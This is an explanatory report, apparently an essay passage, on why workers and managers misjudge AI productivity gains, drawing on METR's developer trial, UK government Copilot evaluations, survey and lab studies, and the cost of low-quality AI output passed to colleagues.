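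Selection also affects these reviews, because people choose whether to write one and whether to mention AI. Axios reports that Glassdoor found a quarter of the reviews listing AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs, so some comments about AI may mostly be about losing colleagues. The people who mention AI have probably changed as well. HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* reports that 81% of AI-related reviews were positive in 2019 and 43% in 2026, but far fewer people used AI at work in 2019, and many of those who mentioned it then may have worked in the technology industry.

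To show that sentiment affects productivity, researchers would need something that changed employees' feelings about AI without changing the tools, the managers or the state of the business. A company could, for instance, introduce the same AI system in every team and guarantee jobs in some teams chosen at random. If the teams with guarantees then got more done than the others, Ma's explanation would look much stronger.

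### Which explanations hold up

The best-supported explanation is that managers and frontline workers do different work. Savings clearly depend on the task, and the surveys with the widest gaps asked people about their own weeks. Correcting other people's AI output could widen the gap. If an employee saves 1.8 hours on writing but loses an hour and a quarter to these corrections, the net saving is about half an hour. A manager who saves 6 hours and corrects nothing is then almost five and a half hours ahead, even if neither exaggerates. This comparison is only an illustration, because nobody has recorded how many hours people at each level spend writing or correcting AI output.

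Strong evidence also shows that some workers misreport their use of AI to their employers. Workers both exaggerate and hide what AI does for them, so it is unclear whether this makes managers too optimistic overall. The explanations based on managers' own experience and on what each group has at stake are plausible but have weaker evidence. Researchers disagree about how much executives use AI, and the clearest evidence of self-interested answers comes from workers, who admit to bias in both directions.

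A better survey could separate several of these explanations. Researchers would ask managers and their own staff about the same tasks, with separate questions about time saved and time spent on corrections. They could also tell a randomly chosen half of the staff that their manager would see their answers. Comparing the two halves would show how much staff change their answers when they expect their manager to see them.

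## What happens when users' estimates are checked against measured time?

Asking managers and their staff about the same tasks would show where they disagree. Finding out who is right also requires comparing their estimates with a measured effect, and few studies provide both. In the best-known study, a trial that METR ran in early 2025, software developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

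### How the trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

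Each developer listed real work they wanted to do on the project, such as fixing bugs or adding features, preferably in tasks that would take two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, usually by a simulated coin toss, whether they could use AI on it. Because the tasks were defined before that decision, using AI couldn't make developers look more productive by leading them to split one job into three. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

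When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers usually recorded their screens, and they logged the time they actively spent on each task, including any changes they made after a colleague's review. They did not log the days spent waiting for that review or the colleague's time, so the fifty minutes of reviewing in the invoice example would not have counted.

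Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

where E stands for the expected, or average, time. If S is −50%, tasks take half as long when developers can use AI. If it is 0, AI makes no difference, and if it is 100%, tasks take twice as long.

METR asked developers for a second estimate after the study. It also explained the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to predict the result, offering payments for accuracy. The table applies each figure to a task that takes two hours without AI.

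| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI is allowed | A 120-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 143 minutes |

Both the developers and the outside experts expected AI to save time, but it made the work take longer. The experts' forecasts were further off than those of the developers, who knew the projects. After many hours of using the tools in the trial, the developers had changed their average estimate by only four percentage points.

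The measured figure needed some adjustment, because chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%. To correct for difficulty, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The effect is S = e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The forecasts are safe to use in the equation because developers made them before they knew whether they could use AI.

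Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, writes on domenic.me that the 95% confidence interval was roughly 2% to 40% more time. The true slowdown could therefore have been very small or about twice the headline figure.

### Where the developers went wrong

Suppose a task would take 120 minutes without AI and takes 143 minutes with it. A developer who remembers the 143 minutes correctly but believes AI cut the time by 20% must think the task would have taken about 179 minutes without AI, since 80% of 179 is 143. The whole error is in their estimate of the time without AI, which is 59 minutes, or almost 50%, too high.

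A developer can easily time a task by noting when they start and stop, but nobody observes how long the same task would have taken without AI. Participants in the trial were better placed than most users to estimate this, because they had recently done similar work without AI. But those were different tasks, and some took many times longer than others. Denicola fixed one bug without AI in 6 minutes after forecasting 20, and spent over four hours with AI on a performance problem after forecasting half an hour. A developer looking back over nine tasks done one way and ten the other would find a 19% difference almost impossible to spot. Even METR's estimate, which used 246 tasks and corrected for their difficulty, had a wide confidence interval.

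This explains why one developer's estimate would be imprecise, but imprecision alone should produce errors in both directions. The average estimate heavily favoured AI, so something about using it, or about what people expected, must have biased the estimates.

Screen recordings support the measured times, which, like the estimates, came from the developers. When Becker and colleagues used the lengths of the recordings instead of the logged times, they found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the logs for the same tasks. Individual entries may have been less accurate, since the researchers excluded from a more detailed analysis any task whose log and recording differed by more than 20%. But on average, the developers logged their time accurately enough to measure the effect, even though their estimates of it were off by 39 percentage points.

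In the recordings that the researchers checked, developers used AI in three of the 54 from tasks where it was forbidden, and didn't use it in about 16% of those from tasks where it was allowed. Both kinds of exception would make the two groups more alike, so they can't explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle slightly more often. These shares may not apply to long tasks, because the researchers labelled the shorter recordings first.

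The developers were reasonably good at judging how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings (a third or more), and the slowdown was greater on tasks where they forecast smaller savings. A developer might therefore judge well which of two tasks to give to an AI agent, but be wrong about how much time it would save on either.

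### How far to trust the slowdown

The sample of sixteen developers is small, but each developer worked both with and without AI, which reduces the influence of differences between people. Several other ways of calculating the effect gave similar results, and Becker and colleagues estimate that three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI. Even so, the interval around the estimated slowdown comes close to zero, and it was somewhat wider under one method that accounts for which developers were sampled. It would therefore be reasonable to doubt that AI slowed these developers down at all.

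The evidence for a gap between estimated and measured time is stronger. Even if AI had added only 2% to the time, developers who believed it had cut 20% would have been wrong by 22 percentage points. Their estimate could be right only if the true effect were far outside the interval.

The developers knew their projects unusually well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. The trial's results support this explanation, since the slowdown was larger on tasks where developers said they had a lot of experience and on tasks where they needed little documentation. Several said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as why a strange-looking line was needed to handle older data. Becker and colleagues accept that AI might save a lot of time on small, new projects or in unfamiliar code, and claim only that it didn't in this trial.

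A more common complaint was that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues reply that those who had used it were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and that leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The trial provides little evidence about very experienced users. The only developer then known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer reported over 100 hours of experience before the trial, and including that person's tasks would bring the estimated speedup for these users to roughly zero.

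Denicola maintains jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser for purposes such as automated testing, and had little experience with coding agents before the trial. Denicola doubts that inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown, because the agent wasn't hard to learn, and the essay describes more specific problems. When writing tests, the agent ignored the conventions in neighbouring files, so Denicola had to keep checking its work and rewriting the prompt. It would write three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong again. A Gemini model kept adding a constant that wasn't in the official web specification, and produced long arguments that it belonged there.

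Looking back over these notes, Denicola wasn't surprised that AI was "a drag on velocity, while subjectively feeling like a speedup". Repetitive work had become a kind of game of trying to get the agent to do everything, which was more fun than writing the code by hand, but Denicola didn't think it was faster.

People who overestimate how much time a tool saves them may still have good reasons to use it. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort. AI may also have led them to do more on each task. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, although the difference could easily be due to chance, and more code is not necessarily more useful. If they were adding worthwhile features, the measured time would understate AI's benefit. However, developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were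 slowed down less than the others, whereas this explanation predicts that they would be slowed down more.

Being in a study could also have affected the result. Some developers said that taking part led them to use AI more than was sensible. Denicola points out that the screen recording discouraged distractions. If it made people concentrate unusually hard without AI, but left them with little to do while an agent was running, the trial would exaggerate the slowdown in an ordinary working week. Most developers told METR that the recording and other procedures hadn't affected them much, but they may not have noticed the effect.

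The 19% slowdown comes from data collected from February to June 2025, and most of the tasks date from the first two months (METR, 2026). Denicola used agents on one task at a time, but by July 2025 expected more from running several in parallel. In a statement quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), METR said AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, though its later trial gave only weak evidence of how much.

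The age of the tools matters less when asking whether people can tell how much AI helps them, because even with better tools, users can't see how long a task would have taken without AI. But we can't assume that the size of the error in 2025 applies to newer tools. If AI now halves the time a task takes, a developer who guesses that it saves 50% of the time is right, and one who guesses 20% is underestimating it.

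### Other research on coding tools

If people often overestimate how much AI helps, studies that ask for opinions should report better results than studies that measure outcomes. Wittig and colleagues found this pattern in their review of 45 papers on AI coding assistants. In the 27 papers that dealt explicitly with productivity, they classified 167 results by direction. Among results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% were negative, compared with 55% and 14% among those based on objective measures. The objective results were more likely to show no effect.

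The review provides weaker evidence than METR's trial, because the perceptions and the measurements usually concern different work. One paper might ask developers whether they feel more productive, while another might count bugs in code. Their results could differ even if nobody misjudged anything. The review also counts only the direction of each result, so it treats a saving of 2% the same as one of 50%. Some papers contributed several results, and the review describes its statistical tests as exploratory.

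The wording of questions probably accounts for part of the difference. Wittig and colleagues explain that a developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" might mean that the tool had no effect or that it lowered their productivity. A survey that offers only this statement can clearly record a benefit but not a harm. Results were also positive more often when papers only described a tendency (82%) than when they tested for an effect statistically (54%).

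Five of the eight results on how developers assessed the tools themselves were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output. A developer can complain about an agent's mistakes every day and still believe that it saves them an hour. More than half of the objective results were also positive, so the review doesn't support the idea that the benefits exist only in users' minds.

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) lists the difference between self-reports and independent measurements as one of six patterns in research on AI-assisted programming. The review relies heavily on METR's trial, so it adds little independent confirmation. It suggests that measurements conflict because AI saves time on new code but saves less, or even slows developers down, on mature code. No study in the review was designed to test this. If this explanation is correct, a developer who forms an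 impression of AI on a weekend project could easily overestimate how much it will help with a ten-year-old product at work.

Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*. Respondents reported substantial benefits, including faster work, but most of their organisations had no objective measures of productivity or quality to check these reports against. Giray and colleagues therefore treat the benefits as practitioners' opinions.

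### Microsoft Copilot in the British civil service

At about the same time, the British government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot (a different product from GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant). It drafts documents, writes emails and summarises meetings inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Several departments evaluated it, using methods that ranged from a single survey question to timed exercises.

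The largest evaluation is the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which covered 20,000 civil servants in the last three months of 2024. It reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. It based this figure on a survey of 7,115 users and did not time any work. The users estimated their daily saving by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes.

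The people who answered the survey were probably keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If those 20% saved nothing and everyone else saved as much as the surveyed users reported, the average saving per licence would be about 21 minutes a day. That would still be large if the estimates were accurate, which the survey could not establish.

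The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same experiment but also ran its own evaluation with 1,000 licences, reported in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It asked staff to keep a diary for a week. Each time they used Copilot, they recorded how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department received 300 usable diaries, 82% of them from people who had volunteered for the pilot.

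Diaries rely less on memory, but people still have to imagine what they would have done without Copilot. The department adjusted their answers by counting all the time spent on a task as a loss if they didn't use what Copilot produced, or if they had done the task only because they had Copilot. For example, if someone spent half an hour making an illustration that would have taken two hours by hand, the diary would show a saving of an hour and a half. If they would never have made the illustration without Copilot, the department would record a loss of half an hour instead.

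The adjustments reduced the total saving from about 4.7 hours per person that week to about 2 hours, or from roughly 56 minutes a day to 24 over five working days. The totals come from multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of times it appears in the diaries. The average for generating an image fell from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour, and the average saving for analysing data fell from 2 hours to 0.6.

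The lower figure is very close to the 26 minutes from the cross-government survey, but both could be wrong because they depend on what users believed. The diary figure is also that low only because of a harsh correction, which counts every additional task as worthless even though some of the extra data analysis may have been useful. Without a correction of this kind, though, the department would have credited Copilot with saving time on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

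To check the diaries, the department watched people at work. It timed six people with Copilot and five without as they did short exercises, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Average saving in diaries | After both adjustments | Timed with Copilot | Timed without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
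| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |
| Making slides | 0.8 hours | 0 hours | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |
| Analysing data | 2.0 hours | 0.6 hours | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |

The hours saved in the diaries can't be compared directly with the minutes saved in the exercises, since real reports and analyses are often much longer than those in the exercises, but it is possible to compare whether Copilot saved time in each. Both showed that it saved a lot of time on summaries, and the Copilot users' summaries also received higher marks. Both showed little or no saving on emails. People believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but in the exercise those who used it took 22% longer and did worse work.

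Time savings are hard to interpret without also measuring the quality of the work. In the timed exercise, Copilot users finished their slides eight minutes (42%) sooner than people without it, although the adjusted diaries showed no time saving for slides. But the Copilot users' slides scored an average of 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the other group. Fixing the errors could have taken longer than eight minutes, and the exercise ended before anyone had to do so.

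The average for each task in the timed exercises comes from only a few people, so one person who was good with spreadsheets could have reversed the result for data analysis. Copilot was also not randomly assigned, and the department found the comparison group by asking Copilot users to name colleagues in similar jobs. The department advises treating them only as a supplement to its other findings. The exercises are a reason to doubt the diaries on data analysis, but they don't show that civil servants generally overestimate Copilot the way METR's developers overestimated their tools.

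The Department for Work and Pensions tried to avoid relying on users' guesses about how long their work would have taken without Copilot. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group, and analysed the results statistically. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, and 90% of users said that Copilot saved them time. With a comparison group, researchers can estimate how long work takes without Copilot from other people's answers. But the two groups have to be alike in other respects, and survey answers about time are still self-reports.

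The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive, but it had collected little data on the question. It interviewed only six colleagues without Copilot, and they hadn't noticed any improvement. Some Copilot users said they had used the saved time for strategic work, while others had used it for training or a lunchtime walk. Those who went for a walk may have estimated their time savings accurately, even if the department got no extra work from them.

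## Why do people misjudge how much an AI tool helps them?

The developers in METR's study logged their hours fairly accurately but still misjudged the effect of AI, so poor timekeeping alone can't explain the gap between estimates and measurements. Researchers have suggested several other causes, some of which they have at least partly tested on AI users. They inferred the rest from interviews, users' comments or simple arithmetic.

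### The missing comparison

Users can't see how long their work would have taken without AI, but researchers can test how well people estimate that time. People seem to estimate it well for short, familiar tasks.

For *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake, or thanking someone for coming to a birthday party. A sample of 600 US adults predicted how long the tasks would take. A second sample of 1,001 people, including some from the first, were randomly assigned to do the tasks alone or with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

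| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

On average, people accurately predicted how long they would take without AI but greatly overestimated how much time AI would save them. The measured saving was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and on the easier tasks AI made people ten seconds slower. The forecasters seem to have given little thought to the time needed to write a prompt. They expected the whole job to take 43 seconds with AI, but people who did it spent 49 seconds on the prompt alone. The forecasters were less optimistic about help from a highly intelligent stranger, which they predicted would save only about 11 seconds.

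METR's developers made the opposite error, misjudging how long tasks take without AI. Both results make sense, because most adults have done sums and written thank-you notes by hand for years, whereas a developer rarely fixes the same bug twice. The experiment compared the averages of two samples, so individual forecasts could still have been badly wrong in either direction.

Practice with AI does not seem to correct the error. In another experiment with 592 people, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do them by hand, and then let everyone choose how to do two easy ones. People who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by hand. They were also less inclined to agree that the tasks were faster by hand, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. This is consistent with the idea that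 using AI teaches people nothing about working by hand. But people gave their opinions after making their choices, and whichever method they chose, they tended to say it was the faster one, so some may have been justifying a habit.

### Less effort can feel like less time

A task that takes little effort may also seem to take little time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) timed 836 people on a similar set of tasks and asked how demanding, rushed and stressful each task felt. On average, AI made no clear difference to how long the tasks took, but it lowered reported effort by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Time and effort were only weakly correlated (0.26). Yu and colleagues suggest that people notice the drop in effort and conclude that they have saved time.

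This would fit comments from some of METR's developers, who found working with AI easier even though it took longer. However, the experiment didn't test the idea directly. The people who overestimated the savings were forecasting and hadn't just done the tasks, so any impression of ease must have come from using AI elsewhere. Frequent users might then be expected to make larger errors, but they didn't. People who disliked hard thinking did expect AI to save them more time, which is some evidence of a link between ease and expected savings.

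AI doesn't always reduce effort. On one logic problem, GPT-4o tended to give long, abstract answers, and people took almost two minutes longer with it than without it. Forecasters had expected it to save more than two minutes. In the experiments where people could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, perhaps because people turned to the chatbot when they found a task hard.

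A direct test of whether using AI makes people underestimate how long they work would randomly assign them to work with or without AI, hide the clock, and ask them immediately afterwards how long they had been working. This explanation would look much stronger if only the AI users guessed too low.

### Waiting and doing several things at once

Some developers in METR's later trial, which began in August 2025, found it hard to report how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

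In the invoice example, the agent worked for fifteen minutes. Suppose the developer spent five minutes writing the request and five checking the result, and answered emails in between. The fix took ten minutes of the developer's attention but 25 minutes from start to finish. If it would have taken an hour by hand, AI saved either 50 minutes or 35. The larger figure is reasonable if the emails needed answering anyway and switching between tasks didn't slow the developer down. The time saved is even harder to measure when three agents run for an hour, because the developer could divide the hour between the three tasks or count it three times.

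METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven technical staff working with Claude Code to estimate that their AI-assisted tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR suggests that running more agents at once may raise the estimate, and warns that the true productivity gain is probably much lower.

Nobody has tested whether running several agents at once makes people overestimate how much AI helps them. Someone who runs three agents for an hour and counts that hour once for each agent would underestimate the help. Waiting for the AI probably explains little of the error in developers' estimates in METR's early-2025 trial, since it took up only about 4% of their time.

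### Tasks that AI makes cheap

Suppose an analyst who works 40 hours a week uses an AI agent to help build a dashboard. The work takes one hour instead of ten, and the analyst reports that AI saved nine hours. But the team barely needed the dashboard, and nobody would have built it by hand. If it was worth about as much as half an hour of the analyst's usual work, the analyst's output that week was worth 39.5 hours of usual work, compared with 40 without AI.

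This kind of accounting becomes more misleading as the speedup grows. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The whole week's tasks would have taken 156 hours without AI (36 + 4 × 30), so the person could claim to work 3.9 times as fast, even if the website mattered little.

In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, staff credited Copilot with saving time on images they would never have made without it. Researchers can make a similar mistake. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the Claude chatbot could raise overall productivity by about 17%, assuming it cuts the time for the tasks people use it for by 80%. METR thinks this is probably too high, because people bring Claude the parts of a job where it helps most. A translator who gets one paragraph done five times faster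 may not be able to translate everything that fast.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 to find out whether people give different answers about speed and value. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers.

METR found most participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their professional contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. About 70% of participants were paid an average of $200. Half regularly used Claude Code, so the sample probably contains unusually many people interested in AI.

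The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, but was surprised that the difference wasn't larger.

The same people answered both kinds of question, so the low response rate is more reason to doubt the size of the gains than the difference between them. But the 3x figure is somewhat fragile, because a different cut-off for excluding careless answers could change the median for speed. METR scored answers for signs of carelessness, such as working hours that added up to an impossible total, and removed 10 of the original 359 respondents.

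The questions about value also gave inconsistent results. One asked how long last month's work would have taken without AI, and another asked what fraction of its value the respondent could have produced without AI. METR designed these questions to give matching answers. For example, someone who would have needed two months should have said they could have produced half the value in one month. But the answers differed noticeably. METR also asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire. It expected higher answers to this question but found no clear sign of them.

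These discrepancies suggest that people don't already have a figure for AI's value in mind and work one out when asked. Still, their answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR notes that this is close to the speedup developers in its trial expected at around that time, when AI was actually slowing them down. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026 and expected this to rise to 2.5 times in March 2027.

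METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the trial, or they may have overcorrected. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could examine published work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Two others described AI doing things that METR doubted current agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. The check was informal, and METR acknowledges that its own opinions could have affected it.

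Researchers can also test such claims by asking people what they would give up to keep the tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI at work for that month. METR considers this weak evidence. METR used Claude to estimate salaries from people's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their whole estimated pay. An employee also has little reason to pay for something that mostly benefits the employer.

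### A new idea of normal speed

People who work with AI may get used to its speed. Work done by hand then feels slow, and they may overestimate how long it would take.

Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026), in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, interviewed 14 system administrators and other IT professionals. One said that going back to manual research felt "emotionally... bad", because AI could do a day's work in 15 to 30 minutes. Another couldn't imagine working without AI. A developer in METR's later trial compared doing too much work without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

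The administrators also described a lot of work that such comparisons can easily leave out, including rewriting prompts, testing scripts and correcting mistakes. One said that building a data workflow by hand would take three or four days, whereas AI could supply the code and steps in 15 to 30 minutes. But that code may still need testing and correcting before the workflow works, and the same person complained of having to explain the context to the AI repeatedly.

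The new pace can also affect how people see their colleagues. Some teams can't use AI for privacy or security reasons, and participants said these teams could look slow next to teams that use it, even when their work was just as demanding.

The interviews are good evidence that people's expectations change, but Abou Khamis and colleagues didn't time anyone's work, so it is only an inference that these changes make people overestimate AI's benefits. The changes could instead make people underestimate the benefits if they take the fast pace for granted and forget how much time AI saves. People who stop practising may also become slower by hand. They would then be right that the job would take them longer without AI, even though it wouldn't have before they began relying on it.

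### Judging one's own performance

People may also overestimate how much AI helps them because they overrate the work they do with it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* with 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem, and afterwards estimated how many they had solved.

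Everyone in the first study used AI. The study compared their results with those of 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI in earlier research and averaged 9.45. The second study included a group without AI and offered participants extra money for estimating their scores accurately.

| Group | People | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
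| Study 2, with AI | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

AI users scored higher but overestimated their scores. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which announced the published version of the paper, calls this concerning. But in the second study, people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much. In the first, Fernandes and colleagues found a larger bias among AI users than in the earlier research. The second study is the better comparison because both groups took part under the same conditions, although the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

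These results suggest that people can misjudge how much AI adds to their performance, though they don't show that AI makes people worse at judging the performance itself. In the first study, AI users thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without help, so they believed that AI had added almost five correct answers. On average, they actually scored about three and a half points higher than the earlier test-takers. In the second study, the two groups' average estimates differed by 3.5, almost exactly the difference in their scores. People with and without AI were about equally overconfident, so comparing their estimates gives a good measure of AI's effect, whereas asking AI users to imagine working without it gives one that is too high.

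In both studies, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI were slightly worse at estimating their scores. The correlation was only about 0.2, and people may overrate their technical knowledge too. About 59% of users in the first study relied heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the problem and accepting the response, which gave them little basis for judging whether the answer was right.

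Later evidence also doesn't show that AI makes self-assessment worse. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in groups with and without AI predicted their scores on a final six-question test. On average, they underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had AI with no added feedback or reward. The differences between groups could easily be due to chance. People were predicting a test score instead of looking back on work they had done with AI, so this wasn't a replication of the earlier experiments.

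### What only users can report

People are often poor judges of how long a job would have taken without AI, but they know things about their work that only they can report, such as how tiring it was. If AI makes a task less tiring but no faster, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, measuring time alone would suggest that it didn't help.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Ninety-five people answered both times. They consistently said that AI had improved their productivity, but their reports of mental effort and of their ability to concentrate without interruption got worse. If they had only been expressing enthusiasm for AI, all their answers would probably have been favourable. Completion times would not have shown this deterioration, which could matter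 a great deal to an employer if it leads people to make mistakes or quit.

Self-reports can also reveal work that nobody thought to measure. Eighty-two per cent of the engineers said they spent less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe found that the engineers were now directing the AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes, and call this "supervisory engineering work". It includes planning and steering the work before any code exists, as well as reviewing code, so a company that tracks only the hours spent coding or reviewing would miss part of it.

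Surveys are also cheap, and METR points out that AI companies can easily run them on their own staff. Although METR doubts people's numerical estimates, it recommends surveys as a complement to experiments.

These reports have limitations too. Vella and Blincoe deliberately left "productivity" undefined, so one engineer might have meant lines of code and another finished features. They also surveyed only current users of AI coding assistants, which leaves out anyone who had tried one and given up.

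## What do the people who receive or review AI output notice?

Even a frontline user who knew exactly how much time AI had saved them might not know how much of other people's time it had taken up. Someone else may have to read the report, approve the code or repair the slides before a client sees them. These recipients know whether the work was usable when it arrived, but they often have to guess how much of it AI produced.

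### Adding up everyone's time

Suppose an analyst uses AI to draft a report and saves 60 minutes. The draft is long and repetitive and doesn't give sources for its figures, so each of three colleagues spends 25 minutes more on it than they would have on a draft the analyst wrote without AI.

| | Change in working time | Who would report it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 60 minutes saved | The author, in a survey about time saved |
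| Three readers | 75 minutes lost (3 × 25) | Nobody, unless a survey asks about colleagues' AI output |
| Whole group | 15 minutes lost | Nobody |

The author can truthfully tell a pollster that AI saved an hour. A usage dashboard would show one more active user and perhaps one more document, which also looks good. Workday asked people about correcting AI output they had received from others, but nobody could use their answers to link the readers' 75 minutes to the hour the author saved.

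If AI saves the author S minutes and each of n readers spends R extra minutes, the group saves S − nR minutes. If S is 60 and R is 25, the group would gain 35 minutes with one reader and 10 with two, but lose more than three hours with ten. The author would report saving 60 minutes in every case. R can also be negative. If AI helped a poor writer produce a clearer report that saved each of three readers five minutes, the group would gain 75 minutes, 15 more than the author reported.

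The work AI adds for a reviewer is only the extra review time. In the invoice example, a colleague spent fifty minutes reviewing the agent's fix. If a handwritten fix would have taken forty minutes to review, the agent added ten. But if the developer would never have attempted the change without AI, all fifty minutes are extra. An O'Reilly article makes this point about Anthropic's finding that 27% of its staff's AI-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. Some of that work was valuable, but all of it needed reviewing and testing, which still took much more effort than writing code with AI.

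### Poor work passed to colleagues

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, published a survey about this kind of loss. They popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that "lacks the substance to meaningfully advance a given task" (quoted in MacLellan, 2025). According to Gizmodo, their main complaint was that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver".

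BetterUp reports an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September, although another of its articles gives the sample as 1,004. Forty per cent said they had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took an average of two hours to deal with. BetterUp put the cost at $186 a month per employee, and at $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 staff.

Those two costs match if the $186 a month applies only to the 40% of employees who received workslop, which averages about $74 a month across the whole staff. If every employee lost $186 a month, the annual total would be about $22 million.

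Managers were more likely than individual contributors to say they had received workslop (54% versus 38.5%). The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that 40% of it came from co-workers and 18% went from staff to their managers. Many managers apparently do have to deal with AI's mistakes, at least in work they have to read, which weakens the idea that they overrate AI because they never encounter its mistakes.

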